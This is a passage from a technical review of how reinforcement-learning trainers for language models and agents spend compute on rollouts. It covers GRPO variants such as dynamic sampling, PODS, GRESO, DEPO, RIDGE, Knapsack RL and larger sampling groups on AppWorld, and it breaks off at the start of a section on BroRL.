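A *synchronous* trainer waits for every rollout in a batch before it updates the policy. Xu and Ding simulated a group of agent rollouts in which most finished within 133 seconds but the slowest took 508. The hardware that ran the fast ones would sit idle for about six minutes. Extra rollouts could run during that time without delaying the update much. They wouldn't add many GPU-hours, since the trainer holds the GPUs for the whole wait, but they would still add tokens and tool calls.

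This is why DAPO could argue that dynamic sampling need not slow training down. The argument is strongest when slow rollouts are common. If 5% of rollouts are very slow, a batch of 128 almost always contains one, so doubling the batch rarely adds a delay. If only 1% are, doubling the batch raises the chance of waiting for a slow one from 72% to 92%.

An *asynchronous* trainer starts a new rollout as soon as another ends, and updates the policy whenever enough results have come in. Suppose the hardware can run 128 rollouts at once, the average rollout takes 150 seconds, and the slowest takes 500. A synchronous trainer finishes 128 rollouts in 500 seconds and leaves 70% of its capacity idle. An asynchronous trainer finishes about 427 in the same time.

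If half of these rollouts are useless, the synchronous trainer may fit the replacements into its idle time. The asynchronous trainer has no idle time, so its useful output drops from 427 rollouts to about 213. It is still faster overall, but each discarded rollout takes the place of another one and so adds to its training time.

Grouping rollouts adds a further delay, because GRPO can't compute a group's advantages until its slowest rollout finishes. In another simulation, Xu and Ding assembled a batch of 24 rollouts in two ways. Running six groups of eight and keeping the first three groups to finish took 486 seconds. Starting 48 independent rollouts and keeping the first 24 to finish took 112 seconds.

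Both versions discard half the rollouts they start. Xu and Ding simulated only the durations and did not train an agent. Keeping the first rollouts to finish also changes the training data. On ALFWorld, a success ends the episode early while a failure can use all 50 turns, so the batch would contain too many successes and short tasks. On tasks that need many steps, even a successful rollout might finish too late to be included.

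### Sampling many and training on few

When updates are the bottleneck, a trainer can save time by sampling more rollouts than it trains on. In *Not All Rollouts are Useful*, Xu, Savani and colleagues (2025) compared sampling with updating, using a 3-billion-parameter model on grade-school mathematics. A GPU can generate many answers in parallel, so going from 8 to 512 rollouts per GPU cut the sampling time per token by a factor of 21. Updates ran out of memory beyond 32 rollouts per GPU, so the trainer had to split larger batches and process the pieces one after another.

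Their method, PODS (Policy Optimization with Down-Sampling), samples n rollouts per task and trains on the subset of m whose rewards vary the most. They prove that this subset always consists of some of the highest-reward rollouts and some of the lowest, so the trainer can find it by sorting. With rewards of 0 and 1, PODS keeps equal numbers of successes and failures if it has enough of each. If only four of 64 rollouts succeed and m is 16, it keeps all four successes and 12 of the 60 failures. It then recomputes the advantages within the subset, which gives each success +1.73 instead of the +3.87 it would get across all 64.

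At a pass rate of 0.01, a group of 64 rollouts has a 47% chance of containing at least one success, compared with 15% for a group of 16, but each success still takes 100 rollouts on average. PODS skips updates on surplus failures but still has to generate them.

In six tests on mathematics and chemistry questions, PODS reached GRPO's best accuracy at least 1.7 times as fast. In the four tests on a single GPU, it sampled two to eight times as many rollouts per task as GRPO, so it would look wasteful in a comparison of rollouts per update. In the two tests on several GPUs, both methods sampled the same number, and PODS trained on a quarter of them.

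On a single GPU, results were best with about 64 rollouts per task and got worse beyond 128, as memory filled up and extra rollouts added little variety. Keeping only the highest-scoring rollouts worked less well than keeping both the highest- and lowest-scoring ones, which fits the evidence that ignoring failures hurts RAFT.

Less time would be saved on ALFWorld, where updates take only about 18% of the time for each step in Shi and colleagues' measurements with the smaller model. Training on a quarter of the rollouts there would shorten the step by at most 13%.

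*Cost-aware sampling* also takes length into account. Mohri, Globerson and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Aware Learning*, start from the fact that a long answer takes more computation to train on than a short one. The number of updates a run needs depends on how noisy its gradients are, and the price of an update depends on the length of the answers in it. They minimize the product of the two. The result is to choose each rollout for training with a probability proportional to

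$$\frac{|A_i|}{\sqrt{c_i}}$$

where c is the number of tokens in the prompt and the answer. The exact rule uses the size of each rollout's gradient, which would be expensive to compute, but they found that the size of the advantage tracks it closely. Importance weights correct for the uneven choice.

In a group of eight with one success, the success is seven times as likely to enter an update as a failure of the same length. If the success is four times as long as the failure, it is only 3.5 times as likely. Rollouts from groups where every rollout earns the same reward have an advantage of zero, so the rule never selects them.

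On AIME problems, a 1.5-billion-parameter model matched GRPO's best accuracy with 28% fewer training tokens, and an 8-billion-parameter model did so with 51% fewer. The 51% saving depends on GRPO's slow improvement near the end of training. The 8-billion-parameter model reached its own peak with only 17% fewer tokens than GRPO needed to come close to that peak.

Much of the saving may come from skipping uniform groups. Once Mohri and colleagues had filtered those groups out of the smaller model's training, the best version of cost-aware sampling saved only 13%. The filter didn't improve accuracy, which averaged 70.6% on four benchmarks, against 71.2% for plain GRPO. All of these savings count only the tokens in the updates and leave out sampling, which uses most of the compute for an agent.

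### Charging every generated token to the budget

In November 2026, Singh, Chen and colleagues compared several of these methods on the same budget in *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?* They counted every token a method generated during training, including those in the groups that dynamic sampling discards, and recorded GPU time separately. The study covers 1,668 runs on six models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters.

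Each update used eight mathematics problems with eight answers each. The budget was 12.25 million tokens for one 1.5-billion-parameter model and between 8 and 22 million for the others, enough for plain GRPO to make several hundred updates. Singh and colleagues then measured accuracy on 200 test problems, sampling eight answers to each. They wrote down their hypotheses and main comparisons before the runs and used matching random seeds across methods, because they expected differences of only a point or two.

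The table shows the differences from plain GRPO in percentage points.

| Method | Model | Equal updates | Equal tokens | Equal training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamic sampling | Qwen3, 0.6 and 1.7 billion | – | −1.8 | – |
| Monte-Carlo reward, 4 continuations | Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | +1.5 | −14.3 | −7.8 |
| Monte-Carlo reward, 2 continuations | Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | +1.8 | −11.2 | −5.1 |
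| Monte-Carlo reward, 1 continuation | Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | +1.4 | −6.8 | −2.2 |
| Learned critic, scoring each segment | Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | – | −0.4 | −1.2 |
| Learned critic, as a baseline | Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | – | +0.7 | −0.7 |
| Prompt selection | Qwen3, 0.6 billion | – | +1.7 | +1.0 |
| Prompt selection | Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | – | +0.8 | +0.5 |

The result for dynamic sampling comes from 12 pairs of runs, with a 95% interval from −2.7 to −0.8. It was a secondary comparison, so Singh and colleagues did not adjust it for the number of tests they ran. They attribute the loss to the discarded groups, whose tokens count toward the budget.

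However, plain GRPO also uses tokens on uniform groups. If half the groups are mixed, GRPO makes two updates with four mixed groups each for the same number of tokens that dynamic sampling needs for one update with eight. Both train on the same number of mixed groups per token, so dynamic sampling's lag is more likely to come from making fewer updates. The learning rate in these runs was low, and doubling it raised plain GRPO's accuracy by about two points or more on the 0.6-billion-parameter model. A higher learning rate might therefore have helped dynamic sampling catch up, since its updates are fewer but less noisy.

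#### Scoring the steps of an answer

A *dense reward* gives separate credit to the parts of an answer, while an outcome reward depends only on the final result. The Monte-Carlo version cuts each answer at five points and samples up to four continuations from each point. The share of continuations that reach the correct result estimates the chance of success at that point, and each segment gets credit for how much it changed that chance.

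With four continuations, the Monte-Carlo reward adds 20 partial answers to every original one, and these make up 91% of all generated tokens. At equal tokens, training with this reward makes 50 updates, while plain GRPO makes 584. The Monte-Carlo reward therefore trails plain GRPO by 14.3 points at equal tokens, although it leads by 1.5 points at equal updates. The deficit is smaller at equal training time because the trainer generates the continuations in large batches and doesn't update on them. Updates take 61% of plain GRPO's training time in these runs, a much larger share than on ALFWorld.

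The 14-point gap also partly reflects a tight length limit. The 380-token limit cut off 73% of the model's first answers, so a method with more updates had more chances to learn to finish within it. With a limit of 768 tokens, the gap at equal tokens fell to 6.6 points. At that limit, with the same training time as plain GRPO, the version with four continuations trailed by 3.3 points and the version with one trailed by 1.1, which could be due to chance.

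A learned *critic* removes the need for the continuations by predicting the chance of success from the model's internal state. It did about as well as plain GRPO at equal tokens, but fitting it took extra time, and both versions did slightly worse than plain GRPO at equal training time.

#### Choosing problems before sampling

Only prompt selection led in both tokens and time. Before each update, the trainer draws 24 candidate problems and predicts the model's chance of solving each one from a single pass over its text. It trains on the six with predictions closest to 0.5, plus two random ones. Making these predictions generates no tokens. Choosing eight of the same candidates at random brought no clear gain.

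The results don't fit well with the usual explanation, that problems with a predicted success near 0.5 help because they give more mixed groups. At the standard learning rate, the share of mixed groups rose by 8 to 19 points in every setting, but accuracy rose in only some. On the 0.6-billion-parameter model, aiming at a predicted success of 0.85 improved accuracy by 2.4 points even though that share barely changed.

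The difficulty of the candidates was a better predictor of whether selection would help. Selection helped mainly when the model was likely to fail on the average candidate, because choosing problems with a predicted success rate near 0.5 then moved training toward easier ones. Five of six tests planned in advance supported this, although a predicted gain on a Llama model did not appear. When Singh and colleagues aimed for a predicted success rate of 0.25 instead, final accuracy was 2.8 points lower on one model and 1.0 point lower on the other, which eliminated the gain.

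Prompt selection also helped mostly by speeding up early training. The model trained on selected problems reached plain GRPO's final accuracy with 78% of the tokens, but in a test with twice the budget, its lead over plain GRPO shrank from 1.9 points to 0.5. Plain GRPO with twice the initial learning rate came within half a point of prompt selection.

These runs use small models that write short answers, and none involve an agent. Average accuracy after a short run also favors methods that improve quickly on moderately hard problems. A method that used the same number of tokens to find first solutions to very hard problems could score poorly by this measure and still be worth the compute in a longer run.

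### How much a pass or a fail can teach

The cost of rare successes also has an explanation in information theory. The information in a result depends on how unpredictable it is. For a task with a known pass rate p, a pass or fail carries on average

$$H(p)=-p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits. The most it can carry is one bit, at a pass rate of 0.5. Shi and colleagues' smaller model generated about 5,500 tokens per ALFWorld rollout, if their token count covers a group of eight. The table uses this length to show how many tokens each bit would take.

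| Pass rate (p) | Bits per rollout | Tokens per bit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 5,500 |
| 0.1 | 0.47 | 12,000 |
| 0.01 | 0.08 | 68,000 |
| 0.001 | 0.01 | 480,000 |

At a pass rate of 0.01, a success provides 6.6 bits of information and a failure only 0.014, so a group of eight failures provides about a tenth of a bit. Discarding the group wastes the computation that went into it but loses hardly any information about which attempts work.

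The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), an essay by Toby Ord, applies a similar argument to the whole industry. In pretraining, a model predicts the next token of existing text and gets feedback on every prediction. In reinforcement learning with an outcome reward, it may write thousands of tokens before it gets a single reward. Ord estimates that an hour of reinforcement learning gives a model only between a thousandth and a millionth as much information as an hour of pretraining.

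The ALFWorld figures fit this range. If each token of pretraining text supplied about one bit of information, a rollout would supply 5,500 times less per token at a pass rate of 0.5 and 68,000 times less at 0.01. These ratios compare information per token, whereas Ord compares information per hour, and generating a token usually takes longer than training on an existing one.

But a small amount of information can change a model's behaviour greatly. Feng and colleagues' ALFWorld run used 19,200 rollouts, so its passes and fails carried at most 19,200 bits, or 2.4 kilobytes, and the penalties for invalid commands added some more. Training still raised the success rate from 4.1% to 72.8%. The model had probably learned most of what it needed about kitchens and microwaves in pretraining, so the rewards mainly had to make useful behaviour more likely. When the policy almost never produces that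 behaviour, the rewards have little to reinforce.

The one-bit limit also applies only to the score. A failed run can contain error messages, test results and descriptions of rooms the agent has already searched, which can reveal much more than the score about what went wrong. When GRPO uses only an outcome reward, every failed run gets the same score of zero, regardless of what it contains.

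## Choosing where to spend attempts

A trainer can waste less compute on discarded attempts by choosing more carefully which tasks to try and how many rollouts to give each one. Some methods make these choices before any rollout starts, others stop a group of rollouts partway through, and others vary the size of the group. Most rely on an estimate of the task's pass rate, which is least reliable for tasks the policy has never solved.

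### What eight failures reveal

When all eight rollouts of a task fail, the true pass rate could still be well above zero. Eight straight failures happen 43% of the time at a pass rate of 0.1 and 92% of the time at 0.01. So one failed group isn't enough to tell a task that needs 100 more rollouts from one that the policy can't solve at all. Ruling out a pass rate of 0.01 or more with 95% confidence takes 299 failures in a row, or about 37 groups of eight, and the policy changes while the trainer collects them.

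A Bayesian estimate avoids an exact zero by adding a few imaginary results to the real ones. With half a success and half a failure added, the estimate after eight failures is 0.5/9, or 0.056. With one of each, it is 1/10, so the choice of imaginary results nearly doubles the estimate from the same evidence.

### GRESO: skipping tasks that gave uniform groups

The simplest prediction is that a task will behave as it did last time. *Act Only When It Pays* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested this on mathematics problems while training a 7-billion-parameter model with GRPO. Of the problems that gave a uniform group in one pass through the data, over 90% had also given one in an earlier pass. But about 20% of the problems with an earlier uniform group later gave a mixed one, so permanently removing every problem that gives a uniform group would lose useful tasks.

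Their method, GRESO (GRPO with Efficient Selective Rollout), skips such problems at random. Each training step works as follows:

1. Draw a problem and count z, the number of uniform groups it has given in a row up to now.
2. Skip it with probability

$$1-p_e^{\,z}$$

3. Repeat until there are enough problems, then sample eight rollouts for each and discard the groups that turn out to be uniform.
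4. If the batch is not full, sample roughly as many more problems as it still needs. If it lacks 40 groups and half the groups so far were uniform, GRESO draws 100 problems instead of a full round of 384.
5. Update the policy, then adjust p_e.

The base value p_e starts at 0.5, which gives a problem a 50% chance of another try after one uniform group, 25% after two and 12.5% after three. A mixed group resets the count z to zero. GRESO keeps separate values of p_e for problems the policy always solved and problems it always failed. It lowers the value for always-solved problems by one percentage point when all-solved groups make up at least 8.3% of a step's groups, and raises it by a point otherwise. The value for always-failed problems follows the same rule, with a threshold of 16.7% for all-fail groups.

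Zheng and colleagues compared GRESO with dynamic sampling. The table shows average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks, the number of rollouts used to reach the best checkpoint, and the hours needed for 1,000 training steps.

| Model | Method | Accuracy | Rollouts | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math, 1.5 billion | Dynamic sampling | 48.4% | 7.6 million | 52.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math, 1.5 billion | GRESO | 48.5% | 3.3 million | 37.9 |
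| DeepSeek-R1-Distill, 1.5 billion | Dynamic sampling | 61.0% | 2.4 million | 101.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill, 1.5 billion | GRESO | 60.5% | 1.6 million | 72.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Math, 7 billion | Dynamic sampling | 57.8% | 13.1 million | 178.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math, 7 billion | GRESO | 57.5% | 6.3 million | 88.3 |

Accuracy hardly changed, while training took 28% to 50% less time. Part of the saving comes from the smaller extra rounds in step 4, which a trainer could add to dynamic sampling without skipping any prompts. Late in training, about 20% of groups were mixed under dynamic sampling, compared with over 70% under GRESO.

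For a problem the policy has never solved, z only grows. GRESO keeps p_e at 5% or higher, but the chance of another try is p_e raised to the power z, so it can fall much lower. When p_e is 5%, that chance is 5% after one all-fail group, 0.25% after two and about 1 in 8,000 after three. If the pass rate has risen to 0.01 by the time GRESO tries the problem again, the group will still be all-fail 92% of the time, and z will increase by one again.

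The 16.7% target has a similar effect on the whole pool. If 60% of the problems are unsolved, GRESO keeps lowering p_e until those problems make up about a sixth of the sampled groups or p_e reaches its floor. In Zheng and colleagues' runs, p_e for failed problems first fell, then rose as the model improved. Some hard problems became solvable, while others remained unsolved throughout.

### DEPO: predicting difficulty from the text

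GRESO learns about each problem only from that problem's own history, while a predictor that reads the problem can also use results from similar ones. In *Difficulty-Estimated Policy Optimization*, Zhao, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained a small BERT-based text model to predict what share of eight rollouts would succeed. Their method, DEPO, runs ordinary GRPO for the first 100 steps while the predictor learns from the results, then samples rollouts only for problems with a predicted pass rate between 0.2 and 0.8.

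The predictor has to be accurate near 0 and 1, but a squared-error loss corrects errors there only weakly. It scales each correction by the prediction times one minus the prediction, so a wrong prediction of 0.01 gets about a hundredth of the correction it would get from cross-entropy, which DEPO uses. A second loss keeps the predictions for hard and easy problems apart, because predictors like this tend to drift toward the average.

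With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, DEPO averaged 39.4% on five mathematics benchmarks and used 530 GPU-hours. GRPO scored 37.9% with 528 GPU-hours, and DAPO scored 39.8% with 905. When Zhao and colleagues kept DAPO's other changes but replaced dynamic sampling with the predictor, the score was 40.3% with 530 GPU-hours. With a 7-billion-parameter model, DEPO beat GRPO by 0.3 to 1.5 points, depending on the training data.

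A wrong prediction can do lasting harm because the predictor learns from the rollouts that training produces, and a problem outside the band produces none. If the predictor gives 0.05 to a problem with a true pass rate of 0.3, no rollout of that problem will correct it. The filter also excludes useful problems when predictions are accurate, since a group of eight rollouts is mixed 57% of the time at a pass rate of 0.1. Zhao and colleagues found that accuracy fell when the filter removed much more than 41% of the problems.

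DEPO gives a never-solved problem no rollouts until its prediction for that problem reaches 0.2. Unlike under GRESO, this can happen without a new attempt, because the prediction can rise when the policy starts to solve problems with similar wording. But until then, the policy can improve on the skipped problem only by practising others. The prompt selection that Singh and colleagues tested, which outperformed plain GRPO at equal tokens, partly guards against this exclusion by adding two random problems to every batch.

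### RIDGE: following the mixed groups

A fixed band such as 0.2 to 0.8 may be in the wrong place as the policy improves. Duncun, Ellison and colleagues (2026), in *Follow the Mixed Groups*, let the target move. Their method, RIDGE, keeps a running Bayesian estimate μ of each task's pass rate, using the half success and half failure described above. It gives the task a weight of

$$w=\frac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi(\tau^2+v)}}\exp\left(-\frac{(\mu-m)^2}{2(\tau^2+v)}\right)$$

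where v is the variance of the estimate, m is the pass rate that RIDGE currently prefers, and τ is the width of the preferred band. After each step, m moves a fifth of the way toward the average estimate for the tasks that just gave mixed groups. Uniform groups change their own task's estimate but do not move m.

For agents that use the web, RIDGE divides each task's weight by the average number of searches and page reads it has needed. It is then a quarter as likely to pick a task that takes eight of these calls as an equally promising one that takes two.

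The table shows results for a 7-billion-parameter base model on mathematics and for another 7-billion-parameter model that answered questions by searching a copy of Wikipedia. The second model could make up to five searches and read up to five pages per attempt. Rollouts and tool calls are relative to GRPO, and all results are averages over three runs.

| Method | Mathematics, accuracy | Rollouts | Web questions, exact answers | Tool calls |
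|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 45.2% | 1.00 | 26.9% | 1.00 |
| Dynamic sampling | 46.2% | 1.62 | 27.7% | 1.71 |
| GRESO | 45.5% | 1.28 | 27.3% | 1.33 |
| Target fixed at 0.5 | 47.2% | 1.17 | 29.0% | 1.19 |
| RIDGE | 48.6% | 1.14 | 30.6% | 1.15 |

GRESO again used fewer attempts than dynamic sampling, about a fifth fewer here, but was slightly less accurate. The web results also suggest that the saving extends to at least one kind of agent.

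RIDGE's rollout count is harder to interpret. The published algorithm samples groups for 256 tasks and trains on at most 128 of them. If GRPO sampled only the 128 groups it trained on, RIDGE should have used about twice as many rollouts as GRPO, but it used only 1.14 times as many.

Duncun and colleagues report their largest gain over GRPO, 5.3 points, on questions that need three or more pages, and they link this gain to the penalty for tool calls. But these questions need more calls, so the penalty makes them less likely to be chosen. Removing the penalty lowered the web score by 0.9 points, so it seems to help for some other reason.

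RIDGE's weight for a task that has never been solved keeps falling but never reaches zero. With m at 0.45 and τ at 0.12, a task with eight failures is about 1/60 as likely to be sampled as a task known to lie at m, and a task with 16 failures is about 1/270 as likely. If the mixed groups later centre on 0.3, the relative likelihood for the task with 16 failures rises to about 1/10.

Duncun and colleagues contrast this with GRESO, where a problem the policy has always failed continues to look uninformative until the policy learns to solve it by training on others. However, RIDGE gives old failures as much weight as new ones. A task with 160 early failures has an estimate of 0.003, and even if the policy now solves it half the time, a group with four successes raises the estimate only to 0.027.

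### Selective Rollout: stopping a group partway

A task's history can't show how the current attempts are going. An agent's early commands can, and Zhai and Wang (2026), in *Selective Rollout*, use them to stop a group before it finishes. On ALFWorld, where they allowed 30 steps per rollout, the method runs all eight rollouts for ten steps and compares their commands:

$$d=\frac{1}{28}\sum_{i<j}\frac{\mathrm{edit}(a_i,a_j)}{\max(|a_i|,|a_j|)}$$

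The edit distance is the fewest insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one rollout's list of commands into another's. The formula for d divides this distance by the length of the longer list and averages the result over the 28 pairs of rollouts. A value of 0 means that all eight agents issued the same commands in the same order. If d is below 0.12, the trainer stops the whole group and leaves it out of the update.

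Suppose seven rollouts issue the same ten commands and the eighth replaces four of them with commands that appear in none of the others. The seven pairs that include the eighth rollout have a distance of 0.4, and the other 21 have a distance of 0. The average is 0.1, so the trainer stops the group. If the eighth rollout had replaced five commands, the average would be 0.125 and the trainer would continue the group.

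Zhai and Wang chose the threshold on 100 groups that an untrained 7-billion-parameter model had run to the end.

| Final result of the group | Groups | Stopped at step 10 |
|---|---|---|
| All eight failed | 25 | 10 |
| All eight succeeded | 14 | 7 |
| Mixed | 61 | 4 |

Stopping 21 groups with 20 steps left saves 14% of the possible steps. Even a perfect predictor could save only 23% of the steps actually taken, because it would also have to wait until step 10. In the four mixed groups, every rollout began by opening drawers in the same order, and their results diverged only later. Dropping these groups removed about 3% of the training signal, measured by the size of the advantages.

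The full test compared four pairs of training runs, with and without early stopping, at 60 updates per run. Early stopping cut training time by 10.7%, and the success rate on 50 unseen tasks was 44.0% with it and 41.5% without it. The difference in success rate is not statistically significant, and in one of the four pairs the run without early stopping did better. The models had started at 39.5%, so neither version learned much, and the runs can't show whether early stopping would slow learning over a longer period of improvement.

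Zhai and Wang attribute the possible gain to larger gradients, since the stopped groups no longer dilute the average. But both they and DAPO used AdamW, which offsets most of the difference in gradient size.

Selective Rollout keeps no record of past failures, so a task that has never been solved gets at least ten steps each time it is drawn. The trainer stops the attempts early if all eight agents repeat the same idle commands, but lets them continue into the other 20 steps if they fail in different ways, as happened in 15 of the 25 groups in which every attempt failed. This is sensible because varied failures are more informative.

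Most ALFWorld successes in these runs came between steps 15 and 25, after the decision whether to stop, so stopping can discard a group that would have contained a success. This mistake does more harm on a hard task. At a pass rate of 0.01, only one group in 13 contains a success, and if that group is stopped, it takes another 13 groups on average to reach the next one. The threshold also needs retuning for other group sizes. With 16 rollouts per group, the best setting saved only about 7%.

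### Knapsack RL: unequal group sizes

Instead of choosing which tasks to sample, a trainer can give each task a different number of rollouts. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Knapsack RL*, treat this as the problem of packing the most valuable items into a bag of limited size. The value of giving N rollouts to a task with pass rate p is

$$V(N,p)=\left[1-p^N-(1-p)^N\right]\times p(1-p)^2$$

The part in brackets is the chance of a mixed group. The rest approximates how much one update would raise the pass rate. This estimate is largest at a pass rate of 1/3 and only about a fifteenth as large at 0.01.

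Before each update, the trainer does the following:

1. Take each task's pass rate from the previous pass through the data. The first pass uses equal groups.
2. Find the group sizes that give the highest total value within the budget, with limits such as 2 and 128 rollouts per task. This takes one or two seconds.
3. Run the rollouts as separate jobs, so that a large group does not occupy one machine while others wait.
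4. Compute advantages within each group and update the policy with GRPO.

With 32 rollouts for four tasks, and a minimum of two each, the formula gives the following split.

| Pass rate (p) | Equal split | Chance of a mixed group | Knapsack split | Chance of a mixed group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 8 | 57% | 2 | 18% |
| 0.5 | 8 | 99% | 7 | 98% |
| 0.1 | 8 | 57% | 21 | 89% |
| 0.01 | 8 | 8% | 2 | 2% |

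The total value rises by 12%, nearly all of it from the task with a pass rate of 0.1. But the hardest task loses six of its eight rollouts, because the formula assigns little value to it even if one of them succeeds. The expected number of mixed groups also falls slightly, from 2.2 to 2.1, while the share of rollouts in mixed groups rises from 55% to 81%, since most rollouts are now in one large group that is probably mixed.

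Li and colleagues measure useful gradients by this share of rollouts, and report that their method increased it by 20% to 40%. As in the example, this share can increase without more tasks contributing to the update.

Four models were trained on about 18,000 mathematics problems. Each update used 256 problems and 2,048 rollouts. The table shows average scores on mathematics and science benchmarks.

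| Model | GRPO | Knapsack RL |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill, 1.5 billion | 45.9 | 49.7 |
| Qwen3-Base, 4 billion | 43.2 | 45.1 |
| Qwen3-Instruct, 4 billion | 59.2 | 61.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math, 7 billion | 45.2 | 47.5 |

For the third model, GRPO's scores on the individual benchmarks average about 61.3, not 59.2, so the gain is probably 0.6 points. The 7-billion-parameter model scored 45.5 when trained using Knapsack RL with half the rollouts, about the same as using GRPO with the full number.

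#### When the estimated pass rate is zero

When a task's estimated pass rate is zero, the formula gives every group size a value of zero. Li and colleagues therefore add an exception. They first work out how many rollouts the other tasks need, then divide the remaining rollouts among the tasks with no successes.

The number of rollouts left for the hardest task depends on how many the trainer reserves for the others. Suppose the fourth task in the example failed all eight attempts in the last pass, as it would 92% of the time. If the trainer reserves the average number needed to get a mixed group on each of the other three tasks, they take about 23 rollouts, which leaves nine for the fourth. If it reserves enough for a 90% chance of a mixed group on each, they need 49, and nothing is left. Under the first rule, the hardest task gets more rollouts when its pass rate is estimated at zero than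 it would if the trainer knew the true rate.

Estimates from eight rollouts can also be misleading for the other tasks. A task with a pass rate of 0.1 has a 43% chance of failing all eight and looking impossible. A task with a pass rate of 0.01 that succeeds once gets an estimate of 0.125 and could receive about 20 rollouts in the next pass, which would probably all fail.

The exception matters most late in training, when mastered tasks free up rollouts. Some tasks received as many as 93 rollouts. Yet after 1,000 updates of the 7-billion-parameter model, 3,596 problems still had no successes in their latest group, about 5% fewer than the 3,793 under GRPO with the same budget. Of these, 577 had produced at least one success earlier in training, while the other 3,019, about a sixth of all the problems, had not produced any.

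### Minimizing variance and adjusting as results arrive

Gradient-variance minimization (GVM) can lead to nearly the opposite split. Li and colleagues call it the closest work to theirs, but it is designed for rejection sampling, where the trainer learns only from successes. A task with n rollouts and pass rate p gives about np successes, so the random error in its average gradient has a variance proportional to g²/(np), where g is the typical size of a gradient from one success. For a fixed total number of rollouts, the sum of these variances is smallest when

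$$n\propto\frac{g}{\sqrt p}$$

If g is the same for all four tasks in the example, they get 2, 3, 7 and 20 rollouts, in order of increasing difficulty. The hardest task gets 20 instead of the two it got from the Knapsack formula because GVM is designed to estimate the gradient accurately on every task, while Knapsack RL is designed to maximize the expected rise in pass rates. At a pass rate of zero, the GVM formula divides by zero and would assign the entire budget to tasks that may be impossible, so it needs a limit, just as Knapsack RL needs an exception.

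A trainer can also rely less on old estimates by setting the number of rollouts as results come in. AERO (Adaptive Efficient Rollout Optimization), a 2026 method listed in *A Survey on RLOps for Large Language Models* (2026), does this. In a simple version, the trainer samples four rollouts, then four more only if the first four all succeed or all fail. At a pass rate of 0.5, it uses 4.5 rollouts on average instead of eight and still gets both a success and a failure 99% of the time. At 0.01, it uses 7.8 on average. Three tasks with a pass rate of 0.5 would together save about ten rollouts, which the trainer could use on a harder task.

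Under such a rule, a task that has never been solved uses every rollout up to the limit. For agents, the second round adds another wait for the slowest rollout.

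## Whether sampling more is enough

Methods for choosing tasks divide up a limited number of rollouts, but a trainer with more hardware can sample more. When a task's pass rate is low but not tiny, the gain is easy to calculate. At a pass rate of 0.05, a group of eight rollouts contains both successes and failures 34% of the time, compared with 81% for a group of 32. Researchers disagree about tasks that the policy almost never solves. Some think training looks limited only because the groups have been too small, while others think it mostly makes a model more reliable at things it could already do.

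### Groups of 32 on AppWorld

*Explore More, Drift Less* argues for more sampling, based on experiments with agents. Its main test is AppWorld, a simulation of nine everyday apps with about 100 fictional users. The agent receives a request, writes Python code that operates the apps, reads the output and continues for dozens of turns. Unit tests then check the final state of the apps.

The paper blames the supposed ceiling of outcome-only training on two faults. The first is that small groups rarely contain both outcomes on hard tasks, and when they do, one lucky rollout usually dominates the update. At a pass rate of 0.05, 83% of mixed groups of eight contain exactly one success, compared with 40% of mixed groups of 32. The second is "policy drift", in which repeated training on a small pool of tasks narrows what the policy tries. The proposed recipe, CANOPY, has five parts:

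1. Run the untrained policy to estimate the pass rate of the hardest tasks, then choose a group size that makes most of their groups mixed. At a pass rate of 0.05, a target of 80% requires 32 rollouts.
2. Keep the hardest tasks, which some earlier AppWorld trainers had left out as harmful.
3. Give a reward of 1 only when every test passes.
4. Make one update per batch, so that the data are exactly on-policy.
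5. Give every token the agent wrote equal weight, and add a small KL penalty.

The team trained a 14-billion-parameter model on 90 tasks for 90 steps, sampling 32 rollouts per task at each step. The run produced 259,200 rollouts, or 2,880 per task, and took about 2,690 GPU-hours. Feng and colleagues' smaller ALFWorld run took about 30 GPU-hours.

On 168 ordinary test tasks, the success rate rose from 22.8% to 79.5%, and allowing 100 turns instead of 50 at test time raised it to 83.2%. On 417 harder tasks, some involving apps absent from training, the success rate rose from 19.7% to 66.1% with 100 turns. The model topped the public AppWorld leaderboard in February 2026.

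The team then retrained the model with one setting changed at a time.

| Setting | Test success | Average training reward |
|---|---|---|
| Full recipe | 79.5% | 0.997 |
| Partial credit for passing some tests | 77.7% | 0.999 |
| Equal weight per rollout, not per token | 74.1% | 0.994 |
| Hardest tasks left out | 73.5% | 0.993 |
| No KL penalty | 72.5% | 0.984 |
| Groups of 8 | 63.1% | 0.931 |
| Two updates per batch | 62.1% | 0.946 |

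Using groups of eight lowered performance by 16.4 points, but that run also used only a quarter of the rollouts. The team did not try groups of eight with four times as many steps, which it calls the most important open check on its central claim. The two-update run is also hard to interpret, because it doubled the number of updates and made each one noisier.

The training rewards suggest that unsolved tasks explain little of the gap between groups of eight and groups of 32. With groups of eight, the average reward on the training tasks reached 0.931, so at most about six of the 90 tasks could have ended with a pass rate of zero. The larger groups mainly improved the policy's performance on new tasks.

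In the main run, groups in which every rollout failed disappeared within about ten steps. By then each task had received 320 rollouts. A task with a constant pass rate of 1% would have a 96% chance of at least one success in that many attempts. The experiment is good evidence that larger groups help with tasks that are hard at first, but it has little bearing on tasks that stay unsolved for hundreds of steps, because its pool had none.

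Some of the earlier ceiling may also have come from an unstable AppWorld server. Similar runs levelled off near 47% before the team stabilized it, and comparable recipes reached 73% to 74% afterwards. CANOPY drops rollouts that crash because of the server, since scoring them as failures would penalize the agent for a server fault.

The same approach worked on software repair. A 9-billion-parameter model trained with groups of 16 runs on 5,639 tasks improved from 31.3% to 47.9% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real programming issues. But the reward also penalized runs that produced no usable patch, which scored −0.2 instead of 0. A group of 16 failures could therefore still change the policy if some runs produced a usable patch and others didn't.

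### Hundreds of rollouts per task

Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *BroRL*, raised the number of rollouts per task much further, to 512. They started with a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had stopped improving after 3,000 steps of reinforcement learning with 16 rollouts per task, then continued training it in two ways on the same 64 GPUs.

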